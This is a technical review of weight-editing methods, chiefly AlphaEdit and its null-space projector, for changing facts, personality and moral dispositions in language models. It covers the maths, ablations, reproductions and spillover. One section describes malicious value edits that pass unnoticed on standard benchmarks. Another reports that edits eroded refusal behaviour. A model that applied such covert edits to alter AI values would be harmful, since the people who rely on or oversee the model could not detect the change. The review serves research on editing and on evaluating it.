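# Null-space constrained weight edits for changing traits and values in language models

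## Editing facts, editing dispositions, and spillover

Model editing is a family of techniques that change how a trained language model responds to chosen inputs by directly altering a small part of its weights, without further training. Researchers developed it to update facts. If a model still names a former prime minister, an editing method computes a small correction to one or a few weight matrices so that the model names the current one. The edit should leave everything else the model can do unchanged, and this turned out to be the hard part. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposed forcing the weight update to have no effect on a large sample of inputs whose processing should stay the same. The method has caught on, and *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) uses it as one of three representatives of mainstream editing.

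Other researchers have used older editing tools to edit things other than facts, such as how analytical a chatbot sounds or whether a model calls cheating dishonest. Those tools all assume a particular account of where a model stores facts.

### How an MLP block holds a fact

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token, the hidden state, up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the hidden state. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block then works on each token separately. The MLP block has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them:

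$$k = \sigma(W_{in}\,\gamma(h)), \qquad v = Wk$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state entering the block and $\gamma$ is a normalisation step. The vector $k$ that enters the second matrix $W$ is the *key*, which represents the input being processed. The vector $v$ that $W$ returns is the *value vector*, which is unrelated to moral values. The names come from an old view of a linear layer as a memory. If the columns of a matrix $K$ are many keys and the columns of $V$ are the vectors that should be returned for them, a matrix $W$ with $WK \approx V$ works as a lookup table.

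GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) worked out how the model probably does this. Attention in the early layers gathers the name "Space Needle" into one hidden state at its last token. In a middle layer, the first MLP matrix turns that state into a key, a vector representing the Space Needle. The second matrix multiplies the key to produce a value vector, which contains what the model learned about the building in training, including its city. The layer adds this vector to the hidden state. Attention later copies the information to the word "downtown", where the model predicts "Seattle".

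Meng and colleagues' evidence comes from an experiment called causal tracing. They ran 1,000 factual prompts with noise added to the subject's tokens, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored clean hidden states one at a time to see which ones repaired the prediction. Restoring the state at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for only 1.6. The experiment tested facts with a named subject, and they note that they did not investigate other kinds of learned belief.

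### Writing one fact, then thousands

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method from the same paper, uses this view to overwrite a fact. It is a locate-then-edit method, which means it first finds the layer that holds the association and then solves for a change to that layer's second matrix. Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris.

1. *Find the key.* Run the model on "Space Needle" preceded by 50 short random pieces of text, read off the key at the last subject token each time, and average. Call the result $k_*$.
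2. *Find the value vector.* Use gradient descent to search for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the MLP output at that token. A second term in the search keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the building doesn't turn into something else along the way.
3. *Change the matrix.* Replace $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

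The matrix $C = KK^\top$ summarises which directions keys usually take, and ROME estimates it from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the edited layer stores the new fact. For any other key $k$, the layer's output shifts by $v_* - Wk_*$, scaled by the ratio $(k_*^\top C^{-1}k)/(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$. The edit therefore changes the output less for inputs whose keys overlap less with the Space Needle's, though the formula doesn't force that overlap to zero. The factor $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to overlap in directions that are common in ordinary text.

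Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, investigated why a single ROME edit sometimes wrecked a model, leaving it repeating one word. They found a bug in ROME's published code, which used the averaged key in some places in the formula and the key from the bare prompt in others. Mixing the keys can bring the denominator, which is always positive with a single key, close to zero, and the update can then become extremely large. Their repaired version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere, and it is the version used in the main attempt at personality editing, discussed later. After 5,000 successive edits to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the new fact was more probable than the old one in 97.9% of cases with r-ROME and 62.4% with the original code.

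MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes many facts at once. Let $K_1$ hold the *edit keys*, the keys of the inputs on which behaviour should change, and $V_1$ the value vectors they should now return. Let $K_0$ hold the *preserved set*, the keys on which the layer's output should stay the same. MEMIT looks for the update $\Delta$ that minimises

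$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta K_0\|^2$$

The first term is the error on the new facts. The second is a penalty for disturbing other keys. This is a least-squares problem, so it has a solution in closed form:

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

Nobody can list every key a model learned to use in training, but the formula uses only the product $K_0K_0^\top$. MEMIT estimates that product by averaging $kk^\top$ over a sample of inputs and multiplying by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old associations count relative to the new ones. It also spreads the change over several layers (the third to the eighth in GPT-J) to keep the change to each layer small.

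*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT have the same objective, which is to preserve old associations while memorising new ones. ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT allows some error in it. Both methods trade preservation off against the edit, and AlphaEdit is designed to remove that trade-off.

### Telling a good edit from a bad one

Researchers judge a fact edit on three measures, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues illustrate with an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball. *Efficacy* is whether the edit works, so that the model now favours "baseball" when given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". *Generalisation* is whether the edit also works on rephrasings, such as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" *Specificity* is whether related but unedited prompts keep their answers, so that Kobe Bryant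 still plays basketball. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the first two reliability and generality, and extends generality to questions whose answers depend logically on the edited fact.

The usual test bed is CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements released with ROME. An edit succeeds on a prompt about the edited subject if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, and on a prompt about a neighbouring subject if the old, correct answer remains more probable. Specificity is the success rate on the neighbouring prompts. On GPT-J, single ROME edits reached 99.9% efficacy and 99.1% generalisation, with specificity at 78.9% against 83.0% for the untouched model. MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts into the same model at 98.9% efficacy and 88.6% generalisation, but specificity fell further,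 from 83.5% to 73.7%. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that specificity declined continuously as single edits to GPT-J accumulated, with both ROME and MEMIT.

An edit's measured specificity depends heavily on which unedited prompts the tester chooses. Meng, Bau and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning of one GPT-2 XL layer on two benchmarks. On zsRE, where the unedited prompt is a randomly chosen unrelated fact, accuracy fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact, where the unedited prompts concern similar subjects, the score fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. They concluded that bleedover is most likely on neighbouring subjects and that the zsRE score is a poor measure of damage. This problem is worse when the edit targets a trait.

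### Dispositions in the format of facts

A *disposition* is a tendency that shows across many different inputs, such as a personality trait, a value, or a readiness to refuse. A disposition edit is a weight change meant to strengthen or weaken such a tendency.

ROME's first step is hard to apply to dispositions because it reads a key at the last token of a subject's name, such as "Space Needle", and a disposition like extraversion has no such token. Extraversion shows in a reply about a holiday, in advice on a job interview or in how a story opens, and it has no single correct next word. The common workaround has been to find sentences that express the disposition as if it were a fact, with a subject and a replaceable object.

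*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) did this for moral judgments. Ripa and Davies had GPT-4 generate more than 1,200 templates on the pattern "cheating on an exam illustrates dishonesty", each paired with an unconventional replacement (here, "creativity"), and tried to edit the replacements into GPT-2 XL. With the action in the subject slot, ROME installed the new judgment essentially every time. The edit scored 0.79 when they reworded the verb ("cheating showcases"), but 0.27 when they reworded the action itself. They attribute the low score to the reworded prompt no longer containing the subject phrase from which ROME took its key. That seems right, and it is a bad sign for disposition editing, because someone who had really changed their mind about cheating would apply the new view to "bending the rules during an exam" too. LoRA, an ordinary fine-tuning method that trains small add-on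 matrices, scored 0.86 on the same reworded actions. Neighbouring judgments hardly changed under any method, although Ripa and Davies call their prompts for testing this limited.

**PALETTE.** In *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) edited a far more common subject, the word "I". They took items from an online version of the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people along four dimensions, such as Thinking versus Feeling, and rewrote them as first-person statements. One prompt asks whether emotionally resonating things or factual arguments are more persuasive, then begins the answer with "I usually feel more persuaded by". The subject is "I" and the new object is "factual". r-ROME reads a key at "I" in the context of that prompt and writes in a value vector that produces "factual". One personality change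 consists of twelve such edits, which together take about 27 seconds on a single graphics card.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on two small chat models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Mistral-7B. Each model replied to lines from emotional conversations, and GPT-4o rated each reply as a percentage split between the two sides of a dimension. Editing Qwen towards Thinking raised its average Thinking share from 0.365 to 0.620. The replies were unrelated to the twelve questionnaire items, so the edit showed a kind of generalisation that the moral edits did not. When a speaker said they were watching television after a good day at work, the unedited model opened with encouragement, while the edited model remarked on the speaker's "interesting perspective" and asked which shows they liked.

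The effect is uneven. On Mistral, the same edit moved Thinking only from 0.381 to 0.444, and the edit towards Extraversion barely changed its score (0.476 to 0.485), while prompting the model to be extraverted reached 0.699. Replacing r-ROME with MEMIT weakened the results. Qwen's Thinking share reached only 0.450, and its score for Sensing, the practical and concrete side of another dimension, fell when the edit was meant to raise it. Hwang and colleagues suspect that MEMIT generalises too rigidly for something as varied as personality. AlphaEdit builds on MEMIT's formula, so this is mild evidence that it starts from a weaker method than r-ROME for editing traits.

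To test for side effects, GPT-4o rated the naturalness and coherence of replies on a five-point scale, and the edited models took HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. Most edits barely changed any of the three scores. The exception was the edit towards Perceiving, the spontaneous and unstructured side of the fourth dimension. It lowered Qwen's naturalness from 4.08 to 3.64 and its HumanEval score from 0.14 to 0.10, a drop of more than a quarter in an already low score. The table of results for Mistral matches the one for Qwen in every cell, which looks like a copying error, so this evidence probably covers only one small model. None of these checks measures whether an edit towards Thinking also changed Extraversion, or made the model less honest or quicker to refuse.

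**Behavior Editing.** Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, edited models to behave more or less ethically, using two versions of the fact format. In the first, the subject is a scenario and the object is a response. For the scenario "discussing group project contributions", an edit can change the response from giving teammates credit to exaggerating one's own part. In the second, the subject is a behaviour and the object is a moral judgment of it. They assembled 1,001 scenarios from existing ethics datasets and applied three methods to nine open-weight models: ROME, a restricted form of fine-tuning, and an instruction in the prompt. They could use only the prompt instruction on 20 proprietary models, because outsiders cannot change those models' weights.

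The two methods that change weights worked best at installing the chosen response or judgment, whether benevolent or malicious. Huang and colleagues then made a single edit and measured accuracy on moral questions across many other scenarios. Accuracy rose or fell with the direction of the edit, changing most on questions of justice and virtue and least on questions about duties.

They present this wide shift as a capability of the method, and it is one for someone who wants to change a disposition. But their own definition of the task requires the edited model to give the same output as before on every input outside the edited set. By that definition, a shift in unrelated moral judgments is a large failure of preservation.

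Huang and colleagues' side-effect checks did not detect this spillover because they tested abilities unrelated to the edits. On Llama-3-8B, they tested yes/no reading questions, general-knowledge questions, grade-school arithmetic and logical inference before and after editing, and no average moved by more than 1.2 percentage points. (The arithmetic score of 99.6% before editing is suspiciously high for that model.) They read these results as a sign of "low side effects" and, for malicious edits, of stealth. The stealth reading is fair, but as a test of preservation the four benchmarks have the same weakness as the random unrelated facts in zsRE, which are too far from the edit's subject to detect changes near it. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025) uses the same four benchmarks for edits that tailor a model to a user, and also reports minimal degradation.

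### Spillover, and what an edit should leave alone

*Spillover* is an unwanted change in other traits, abilities or knowledge caused by an edit. Fact edits also cause it, sometimes in ways few people would think to test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes an automated search for differences between the text a model writes with and without an intervention. One difference it found for fact editing was that one model mostly described people as entertainers with film and television roles, while the other repeatedly recast them as exiles, prisoners or assassination victims.

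Unwanted changes are harder to define for disposition edits than for fact edits. Making a model more analytical should change its replies to many prompts, including ones the editor never looked at. A shift in general moral accuracy may be intended in one edit but a side effect in another. Someone therefore has to specify what the edit should preserve before judging which changes are unwanted.

For facts, this is manageable. Fang and colleagues fill $K_0$ with keys from 100,000 randomly chosen subject–relation–object statements from Wikipedia. These cover only part of what a model knows, but they are the right kind of thing to sample, and a tester can compare the model's answer to each one before and after the edit. For a trait, the things to keep are the rest of the model's character and its abilities, and there is no comparable collection for traits such as kindness or candour. There is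 also evidence that traits change together, which suggests that the most worrying spillover is to traits close to the one being edited.

PALETTE and the ROME version of Behavior Editing took no special steps to limit spillover. Their update formula protects other inputs only partially, through $C$, a summary of the keys that a general sample of text produces. AlphaEdit is stricter and removes any part of the update that would act on a preserved set, $K_0$. But it needs such a set, and it was designed for edits that should change the output on a few inputs and leave the rest unchanged. Does the constraint still protect anything useful when $K_0$ has to represent a character, and does it leave room for an edit that should affect the output on almost every input?

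## How AlphaEdit keeps an update away from preserved inputs

AlphaEdit starts from a condition on the update $\Delta$ and the preserved set $K_0$, which has one key per column:

$$\Delta K_0 = 0$$

Any update that meets it leaves the layer's output on the preserved keys as it was, since

$$(W+\Delta)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta K_0 = WK_0$$

MEMIT only penalises departures from this condition, whereas Fang and colleagues search for the best edit only among updates that satisfy it.

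For example, suppose keys had only three coordinates and the preserved keys were $(1,2,0)$ and $(3,1,0)$. An update that gave any weight to the first two coordinates would change the output for at least one of these keys, so both weights must be zero. The update can still give weight to the third coordinate, which is zero in both preserved keys. To edit the key $(2,1,1)$, it makes the whole desired change through that coordinate. The directions at right angles to every preserved key make up the *null space* that gives the method its name.

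### Building the projector

$K_0$ has 100,000 columns, one for each sampled Wikipedia statement, and in LLaMA3-8B each column has 14,336 entries. Because $K_0$ is so large, Fang and colleagues work with the covariance matrix $K_0K_0^\top$, whose size depends only on the length of a key. The two matrices have the same null space because, for any direction $x$, the number $x^\top K_0K_0^\top x$ is the sum of the squared overlaps between $x$ and the preserved keys, which is zero only when every overlap is zero.

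The next step is to decompose the covariance:

$$K_0K_0^\top = U\Lambda U^\top$$

The columns of $U$ are directions at right angles to each other. Each has an eigenvalue on the diagonal of $\Lambda$, which measures how heavily the preserved keys use that direction. Taken strictly, the condition allows only directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero, and there may be none, because 100,000 varied keys can easily touch every direction at least a little. AlphaEdit therefore applies a *threshold* $\tau$ of 0.01. Any direction with a larger eigenvalue counts as used, and the method discards it. The remaining columns of $U$ form a matrix $\hat U$, and the *null-space projector* is

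$$P = \hat U\hat U^\top$$

Multiplying a key by $P$ removes its components along the used directions and leaves the rest unchanged. In the toy case, $P$ turns $(2,1,1)$ into $(0,0,1)$. An update of the form $\Delta P$ therefore acts only on what remains of each key.

The projector depends on the preserved set and not on the edits, so an editor can compute it once and reuse it. It adds almost no running time. A batch of 100 CounterFact edits on LLaMA3 took 223.24 seconds with AlphaEdit and 222.51 with MEMIT.

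### Solving for the update

AlphaEdit changes MEMIT's objective in three ways. It replaces $\Delta$ with $\Delta P$, drops the penalty on $K_0$ because the projector has made it redundant, and adds a penalty on the size of the update:

$$\min_\Delta\; \|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta P\|^2$$

$K_1$ holds the edit keys and $V_1$ the value vectors they should now return. The *size penalty* $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective penalises large updates (Fang and colleagues write the formula with $\lambda = 1$). The matrix $K_p$ holds the keys of facts that earlier batches wrote in. Without the term for $K_p$, a later batch could overwrite those facts without penalty. Because this term is only a penalty, earlier edits get the softer protection that MEMIT gives to everything.

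The problem has a closed-form solution. Let $R = V_1 - WK_1$ be the change in output that the edits still need. Then the update, with MEMIT's beneath it, is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = RK_1^\top (K_pK_p^\top + K_1K_1^\top + K_0K_0^\top)^{-1}$$

The difference in code is about one line. The preserved set is now represented in $P$ instead of in the bracket, where it was traded off against the edits.

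The formula is easier to read for a single edit with nothing before it. With one edit key $k_1$ and a desired change $r$, it reduces to

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = \frac{r\,k_1^\top P}{k_1^\top P k_1 + \lambda}$$

For any other key $k$, the edit shifts the layer's output by $r$ times $k_1^\top P k/(k_1^\top P k_1 + \lambda)$. This ratio is close to the one in ROME, with $P$ in place of $C^{-1}$. AlphaEdit ignores overlap between $k$ and $k_1$ in the directions that the preserved keys use and counts all other overlap in full, whereas ROME only reduces the weight of overlap in common directions.

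Under the single-edit formula, the layer's output changes by the fraction $k_1^\top Pk_1/(k_1^\top Pk_1+\lambda)$ of the desired change, so the edit works only to the extent that its key has a component outside the used directions. If $k_1$ lay entirely inside them, $Pk_1$ would be zero and no update of this form could change the output. This is unlikely to be a problem for a fact about one obscure town, but it is a much more serious possibility for a trait that should show on ordinary inputs.

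### What the guarantee covers

The projection comes from continual learning, the study of how to train one network on a series of tasks without losing performance on the earlier ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) applied it to image classifiers in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, improving on OWM, an earlier projection method that relied on an unstable matrix inversion. At every training step, a standard optimiser (Adam) computes a change to the weights. Their method projects this change into the null space of the inputs that each layer received on earlier tasks, then applies it.

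Wang and colleagues proved that this leaves the network's output on the old training data unchanged. If the first layer's update doesn't change its outputs on the old data, the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and the argument repeats. The proof therefore needs the condition to hold at every linear layer. They also found it unrealistic to expect eigenvalues of exactly zero, so they used an approximate null space made of the directions whose eigenvalues are at most a fixed multiple of the smallest one. In a ResNet-18 image classifier, with the multiple set to 50, the eigenvalues for those directions made up less than 5% of the total at every layer.

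Their covariance covered all the data from the earlier tasks, whereas AlphaEdit's covers only a sample, so AlphaEdit's guarantee is narrower than its abstract suggests. In the abstract, Fang and colleagues say they prove that the model's output stays unchanged when someone queries it about preserved knowledge. The algebra shows only that one edited matrix returns the same vectors for the keys in $K_0$, up to the threshold.

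AlphaEdit edits five layers of LLaMA3, the fourth to the eighth. The other layers satisfy the condition trivially, so Wang and colleagues' argument could in principle extend the guarantee to the final answer. But every token in a prompt has its own key, and attention moves information between tokens. If an edit changes the output at an unprotected token, attention can pass that change to a protected token, whose key in the next edited layer then no longer matches the one in the sample. A prompt's answer is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if the preserved set covers the keys of all its tokens.

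**The threshold.** $P$ keeps some directions that the preserved keys use slightly, so a little of each update gets through. Every direction it keeps has an eigenvalue of at most $\tau$, which gives the bound

$$\|\Delta P K_0\|^2 \le \tau\,\|\Delta P\|^2$$

If $K_0K_0^\top$ is an average over keys, as in MEMIT's estimate, the bound applies to the average disturbance per key. Either way, the disturbance can grow with the square of the update's size, so a large update can still disturb preserved inputs even if the threshold is low. The size penalty must therefore also help preserve them. Its contribution could be considerable, because Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that the default projector on Llama-3-8B is close to the identity matrix.

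**Inputs outside the sample.** An unsampled key is protected only if it lies in the directions spanned by the sampled keys. In the toy case, $(4,3,0)$ is safe because it is the sum of the two preserved keys. But if the size penalty is negligible, the output for $(1,1,0.5)$ shifts by half the change meant for the edit key. A large, varied sample spans more directions, so it protects more unsampled keys.

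Fang and colleagues tested how much the sample's size matters by shrinking it in steps to a tenth. On LLaMA3, efficacy on CounterFact after 2,000 edits barely moved, from 98.90 to 95.21. Specificity dropped from 67.88 to 56.12, which is not far above MEMIT's 51.56 with its usual settings. (On GPT-J and GPT2-XL, the specificity scores for a fifth and for a tenth of the sample agree to two decimal places, so I would put more weight on the LLaMA3 results.)

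The fall in specificity is the paper's best evidence that the preserved set has an effect, though it is hard to reconcile with a projector that removes so little.

### Results after 2,000 edits

In the main experiment, Fang and colleagues wrote 2,000 CounterFact edits into each model, in batches of 100. On LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.90 on efficacy and 94.22 on generalisation, compared with 65.65 and 64.65 for MEMIT. The unedited model scores only 7.85 and 10.58 because the new facts are false and it usually assigns higher probability to the true ones.

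The size of that lead depends partly on the model. On GPT-J, MEMIT had already reached 98.55 efficacy, so AlphaEdit could add only about a point. AlphaEdit improved specificity more, scoring 75.48 against MEMIT's 63.64.

AlphaEdit also preserved general ability much better than the older methods. Fang and colleagues tracked scores on six language tasks, including sentiment classification, paraphrase detection and the MMLU knowledge test. With AlphaEdit, scores stayed at the original level through 3,000 edits, while with the older methods they were approaching zero by 2,000. AlphaEdit also shifted the distribution of hidden states far less than the other methods when the researchers compared 1,000 factual prompts before and after editing. Adding the projection to MEMIT and to two other editing methods, PRUNE and RECT, raised their editing scores by an average of 28.24% and their general ability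 by 42.65%.

AlphaEdit still lowered specificity on LLaMA3, from 89.48 to 67.88. MEMIT lowered it further, to 51.56, but AlphaEdit's loss of more than 20 points looks odd for a method with a proof of preservation.

This happens because specificity tests different inputs from the ones in the proof. One CounterFact edit moves Acolman Municipality from Mexico to Poland, and the test then checks that the model still places Guadalajara, Cancun and Ciudad Juárez in Mexico. The preserved set doesn't specifically include these cities. The projector removes the directions that the sample uses heavily from the Acolman key. If what remains overlaps with what remains of the Guadalajara key, which is likely for two places in Mexico, the edit also pushes Guadalajara towards Poland. These shifts add up over thousands of edits, so the model's answers about the neighbours of each edit can drift even when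 the condition holds perfectly on $K_0$.

The results on zsRE, which tests specificity with unrelated prompts, fit this account. LLaMA3's specificity rose slightly after editing, from 31.89 to 32.55. AlphaEdit protects distant inputs well and close ones less well, but close inputs need more protection when editing a trait.

### An independent reproduction

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the official code in June 2026, changing only what they needed to get it working. They reproduced the main scores after 2,000 edits on all three original models. On Llama3-8B, they measured 99.25 for efficacy, 93.40 for generalisation and 68.96 for specificity, all within about a point of the published figures.

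However, the edited models often generated incoherent text, and their fluency scores (which measure how little the text repeats itself) were 8–15% below the published ones. Suresh and Hariharan traced part of the problem to the code's custom text generator, which seems to mishandle batches of prompts of different lengths. Switching to a standard generator appeared to fix the unedited models' output, but the edited models still produced incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether the editing or a remaining bug caused this.

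This matters more for dispositions than for facts, because a trait shows in whole replies. The CounterFact scores only compare two candidate answers, so a model can do well on them while writing nonsense. If AlphaEdit does damage open-ended text, the damage would not show up in the fact-editing scores, and a test of an edited personality would fail because of the damaged text rather than the personality.

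Suresh and Hariharan also tried five newer models. AlphaEdit worked very well on Qwen2.5-3B, with an efficacy of 99.80 and a specificity that fell only from 84.01 to 79.97, and it worked on two small Llama models. It failed on two others:

- *Phi-3.* Efficacy after editing was 48.85, hardly different from 46.35 before. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Phi-3's design, which merges several weight matrices into one, disrupts the step that locates the subject's key. But they also found that the unedited model gives "Paris" and "Berlin" almost the same tiny probability after "The capital of France is". A test that compares such probabilities is close to a coin toss on this model, so it can't tell us much about the edit.
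- *Gemma-2.* Efficacy reached only 45.25, even after they had fixed a tokenisation error in the evaluation. Gemma-2 normalises the output of each MLP block before adding it to the hidden state. AlphaEdit's method for choosing value vectors assumes that the output is added directly, so the edit may arrive rescaled.

The explanation for Gemma-2 plausibly accounts for the failed edits. Suresh and Hariharan also argue that the normalisation invalidates the assumptions behind the null-space projection, which doesn't seem right. If an update leaves the MLP's output on a preserved key unchanged, normalising that output gives the same result as before. The preservation condition would still hold, and the problem would be in what the edit writes. Still, accuracy on unrelated zsRE questions fell from 12.39 to 0.50, so the edits did widespread damage. Badly chosen value vectors could have caused this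 by producing very large updates, though nobody has checked.

### Beyond 3,000 edits

Fang and colleagues stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 on four models, with these results for efficacy on CounterFact:

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 7.80 | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.20 | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 |
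| GPT2-XL | 22.10 | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |
| GPT-J | 15.70 | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |

A model that assigned probabilities at random would score about 50. After 5,000 edits, all four models score near 50 on this measure and on specificity, so they have lost both the new facts and the old ones.

The recoveries are strange. The standard errors for GPT-J match an evaluation over all the edits made so far, so the 97.83 at 10,000 edits includes the same 5,000 edits that scored 48.28 earlier, and it is hard to see how further editing could restore them. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation, but an artefact at 5,000 edits seems likelier. The 10,000-edit figure for Llama3-8B is better supported, because Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured a similar 66.78 in their own run for *EvoEdit*. AlphaEdit clearly breaks down on this model sometime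 after 3,000 edits, but the exact point is uncertain.

General ability also declined as edits accumulated. By 10,000 edits, Llama3-8B's score had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1 on MMLU and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. GPT-J's scores were much steadier.

XSTest is the most relevant of these tests for dispositions. It mixes unsafe requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, which it should answer. Llama3-8B's score held steady until roughly 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply to the level of the other three models. None of the edits concerned refusal, so editing facts also changed a disposition.

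However, this is weak evidence about refusal in particular. The decline is clear only on Llama3-8B, the one model that started with a good score. GPT-J and GPT2-XL had no safety training, so they had little refusal behaviour to lose. Llama3-8B was also failing at reading questions by the end of the same run, so its lower refusal score may just be part of a general breakdown. A drop in XSTest would have been more worrying if other abilities had stayed intact.

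### Updating the projector as edits accumulate

Lyu and colleagues attribute the breakdown to AlphaEdit's fixed projector, which is computed once from $K_0$. The projector doesn't cover facts written later, so only the penalty $\|\Delta PK_p\|^2$ protects them. As edits accumulate, $K_p$ grows and the penalty gets stronger, until AlphaEdit has to trade off fitting each new batch of facts against preserving the earlier ones. AlphaEdit was supposed to remove this trade-off, but the accumulated edits reintroduce it.

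Their method, EvoEdit, adds each batch to the protected directions once it has been written. It multiplies the batch's keys by the current projector, which leaves the parts that lie outside the directions already protected. It then finds the main directions $Q$ of what is left, again with a threshold, and subtracts them:

$$P_{\text{new}} = P - QQ^\top$$

Later updates then have almost no effect on those keys, and the objective no longer needs a term for earlier edits.

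After 2,000 edits on Llama-3-8B, EvoEdit's efficacy is only slightly higher than AlphaEdit's, at 99.67 against 98.90. After 10,000 edits the gap is large, with efficacy at 98.29 for EvoEdit against 66.78 for AlphaEdit, and specificity at 63.91 against 51.79. Lyu and colleagues also tracked the first 100 facts through 2,000 edits made one at a time, and accuracy on them fell by 53% with AlphaEdit and by 2% with EvoEdit.

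With EvoEdit, the space for new edits shrinks as edits accumulate. A batch of 100 facts can remove up to 100 directions from the projector, so 10,000 facts could in the worst case use up 10,000 of the 14,336 directions in each edited layer of Llama-3-8B. EvoEdit protects earlier edits better than AlphaEdit does, but it relies on the same sample of Wikipedia statements to protect everything the model knew before editing.

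## Whether the projection or the size penalty does the preserving

Two settings in AlphaEdit could protect other inputs. The threshold $\tau$ determines how many input directions the projector $P$ removes, and the size penalty $\lambda$ keeps the whole update small. Fang and colleagues credited the projector with the protection and added the size penalty only "to guarantee stable convergence". Their comparison with MEMIT can't separate the two effects, because AlphaEdit introduces both settings at once. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published ablations, which change one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes.

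### Four ablations

Yang and colleagues wrote about 1,000 CounterFact edits into Llama-3-8B-Instruct in batches of 100, changing the same five layers as Fang and colleagues.

At the default threshold, the projector $P$ has diagonal entries close to one and off-diagonal entries close to zero, so multiplying a key by $P$ returns almost the same key. Only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions have eigenvalues above $\tau$. The projectors for Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo-3-7B look much the same.

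The projector removes the directions that keys use most, so a count of directions could understate its effect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, measured how unevenly keys use directions in layer 8 of LLaMA3-8B. The largest 1% of singular values, which measure that use, made up over 23% of the total, so removing even a few dozen directions could matter.

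The second ablation tested this by switching off the projector $P$ and leaving $\lambda$ unchanged. For most of the $\lambda$ values Yang and colleagues tried, efficacy, generalisation and specificity were almost the same with and without $P$. If the projector did most of the preserving, specificity should have fallen without it.

Changing $\lambda$ had a much larger effect. With the projector in place, raising $\lambda$ from 0.00001 to 10 took all three scores from collapse to normal levels. The size of the updates explains why. At 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude over the run. At 0.0001 they spiked occasionally, and from 0.001 upwards they stayed bounded.

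Some of Yang and colleagues' results suggest that $\lambda$ mostly has to be large enough, although they call it the main control knob. As $\lambda$ varied between 0.001 and 1, the average of the three scores moved only from 88.54 to 87.73 on Llama, and stayed between 75.76 and 77.32 on Qwen. The penalty prevents runaway updates, but it applies equally in every direction, so it can't give chosen inputs extra protection.

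In the last ablation, they lowered $\tau$ so that the projector removed more directions. Specificity rose, but efficacy and generalisation dropped sharply.

### Why a stricter threshold weakens the edit

The directions that preserved keys use most are also useful for the edit. An edit about a Mexican town and a preserved fact about a French one both require the model to represent a town, so their keys probably share some directions. Removing those directions protects the fact about the French town but also removes part of the key that the edit has to act on. *AlphaEdit*'s projection weakens an edit most when the edit's key has a large component along the heavily used directions, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) also points out.

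By the single-edit formula, an edit achieves the fraction $a/(a+\lambda)$ of the desired change, where $a = k_1^\top P k_1$ is the squared length of the edit key after projection and $\lambda$ is the size penalty. The geometry-aware paper calls the ratio $a/\lambda$ the *editability*. The threshold affects $a$, so the threshold and the size penalty together determine how much of the desired change the edit achieves.

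Suppose $a = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$, so the edit achieves 80% of the desired change. If a lower $\tau$ removes three quarters of $a$, the edit achieves only 50%. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.25 would restore the 80%, but the update would be twice as large as the original. It would also disturb other inputs four times as much for the same overlap with the remaining part of the edit key. Lowering $\tau$, with $\lambda$ reduced to compensate, therefore protects the removed directions but causes more disturbance in the others.

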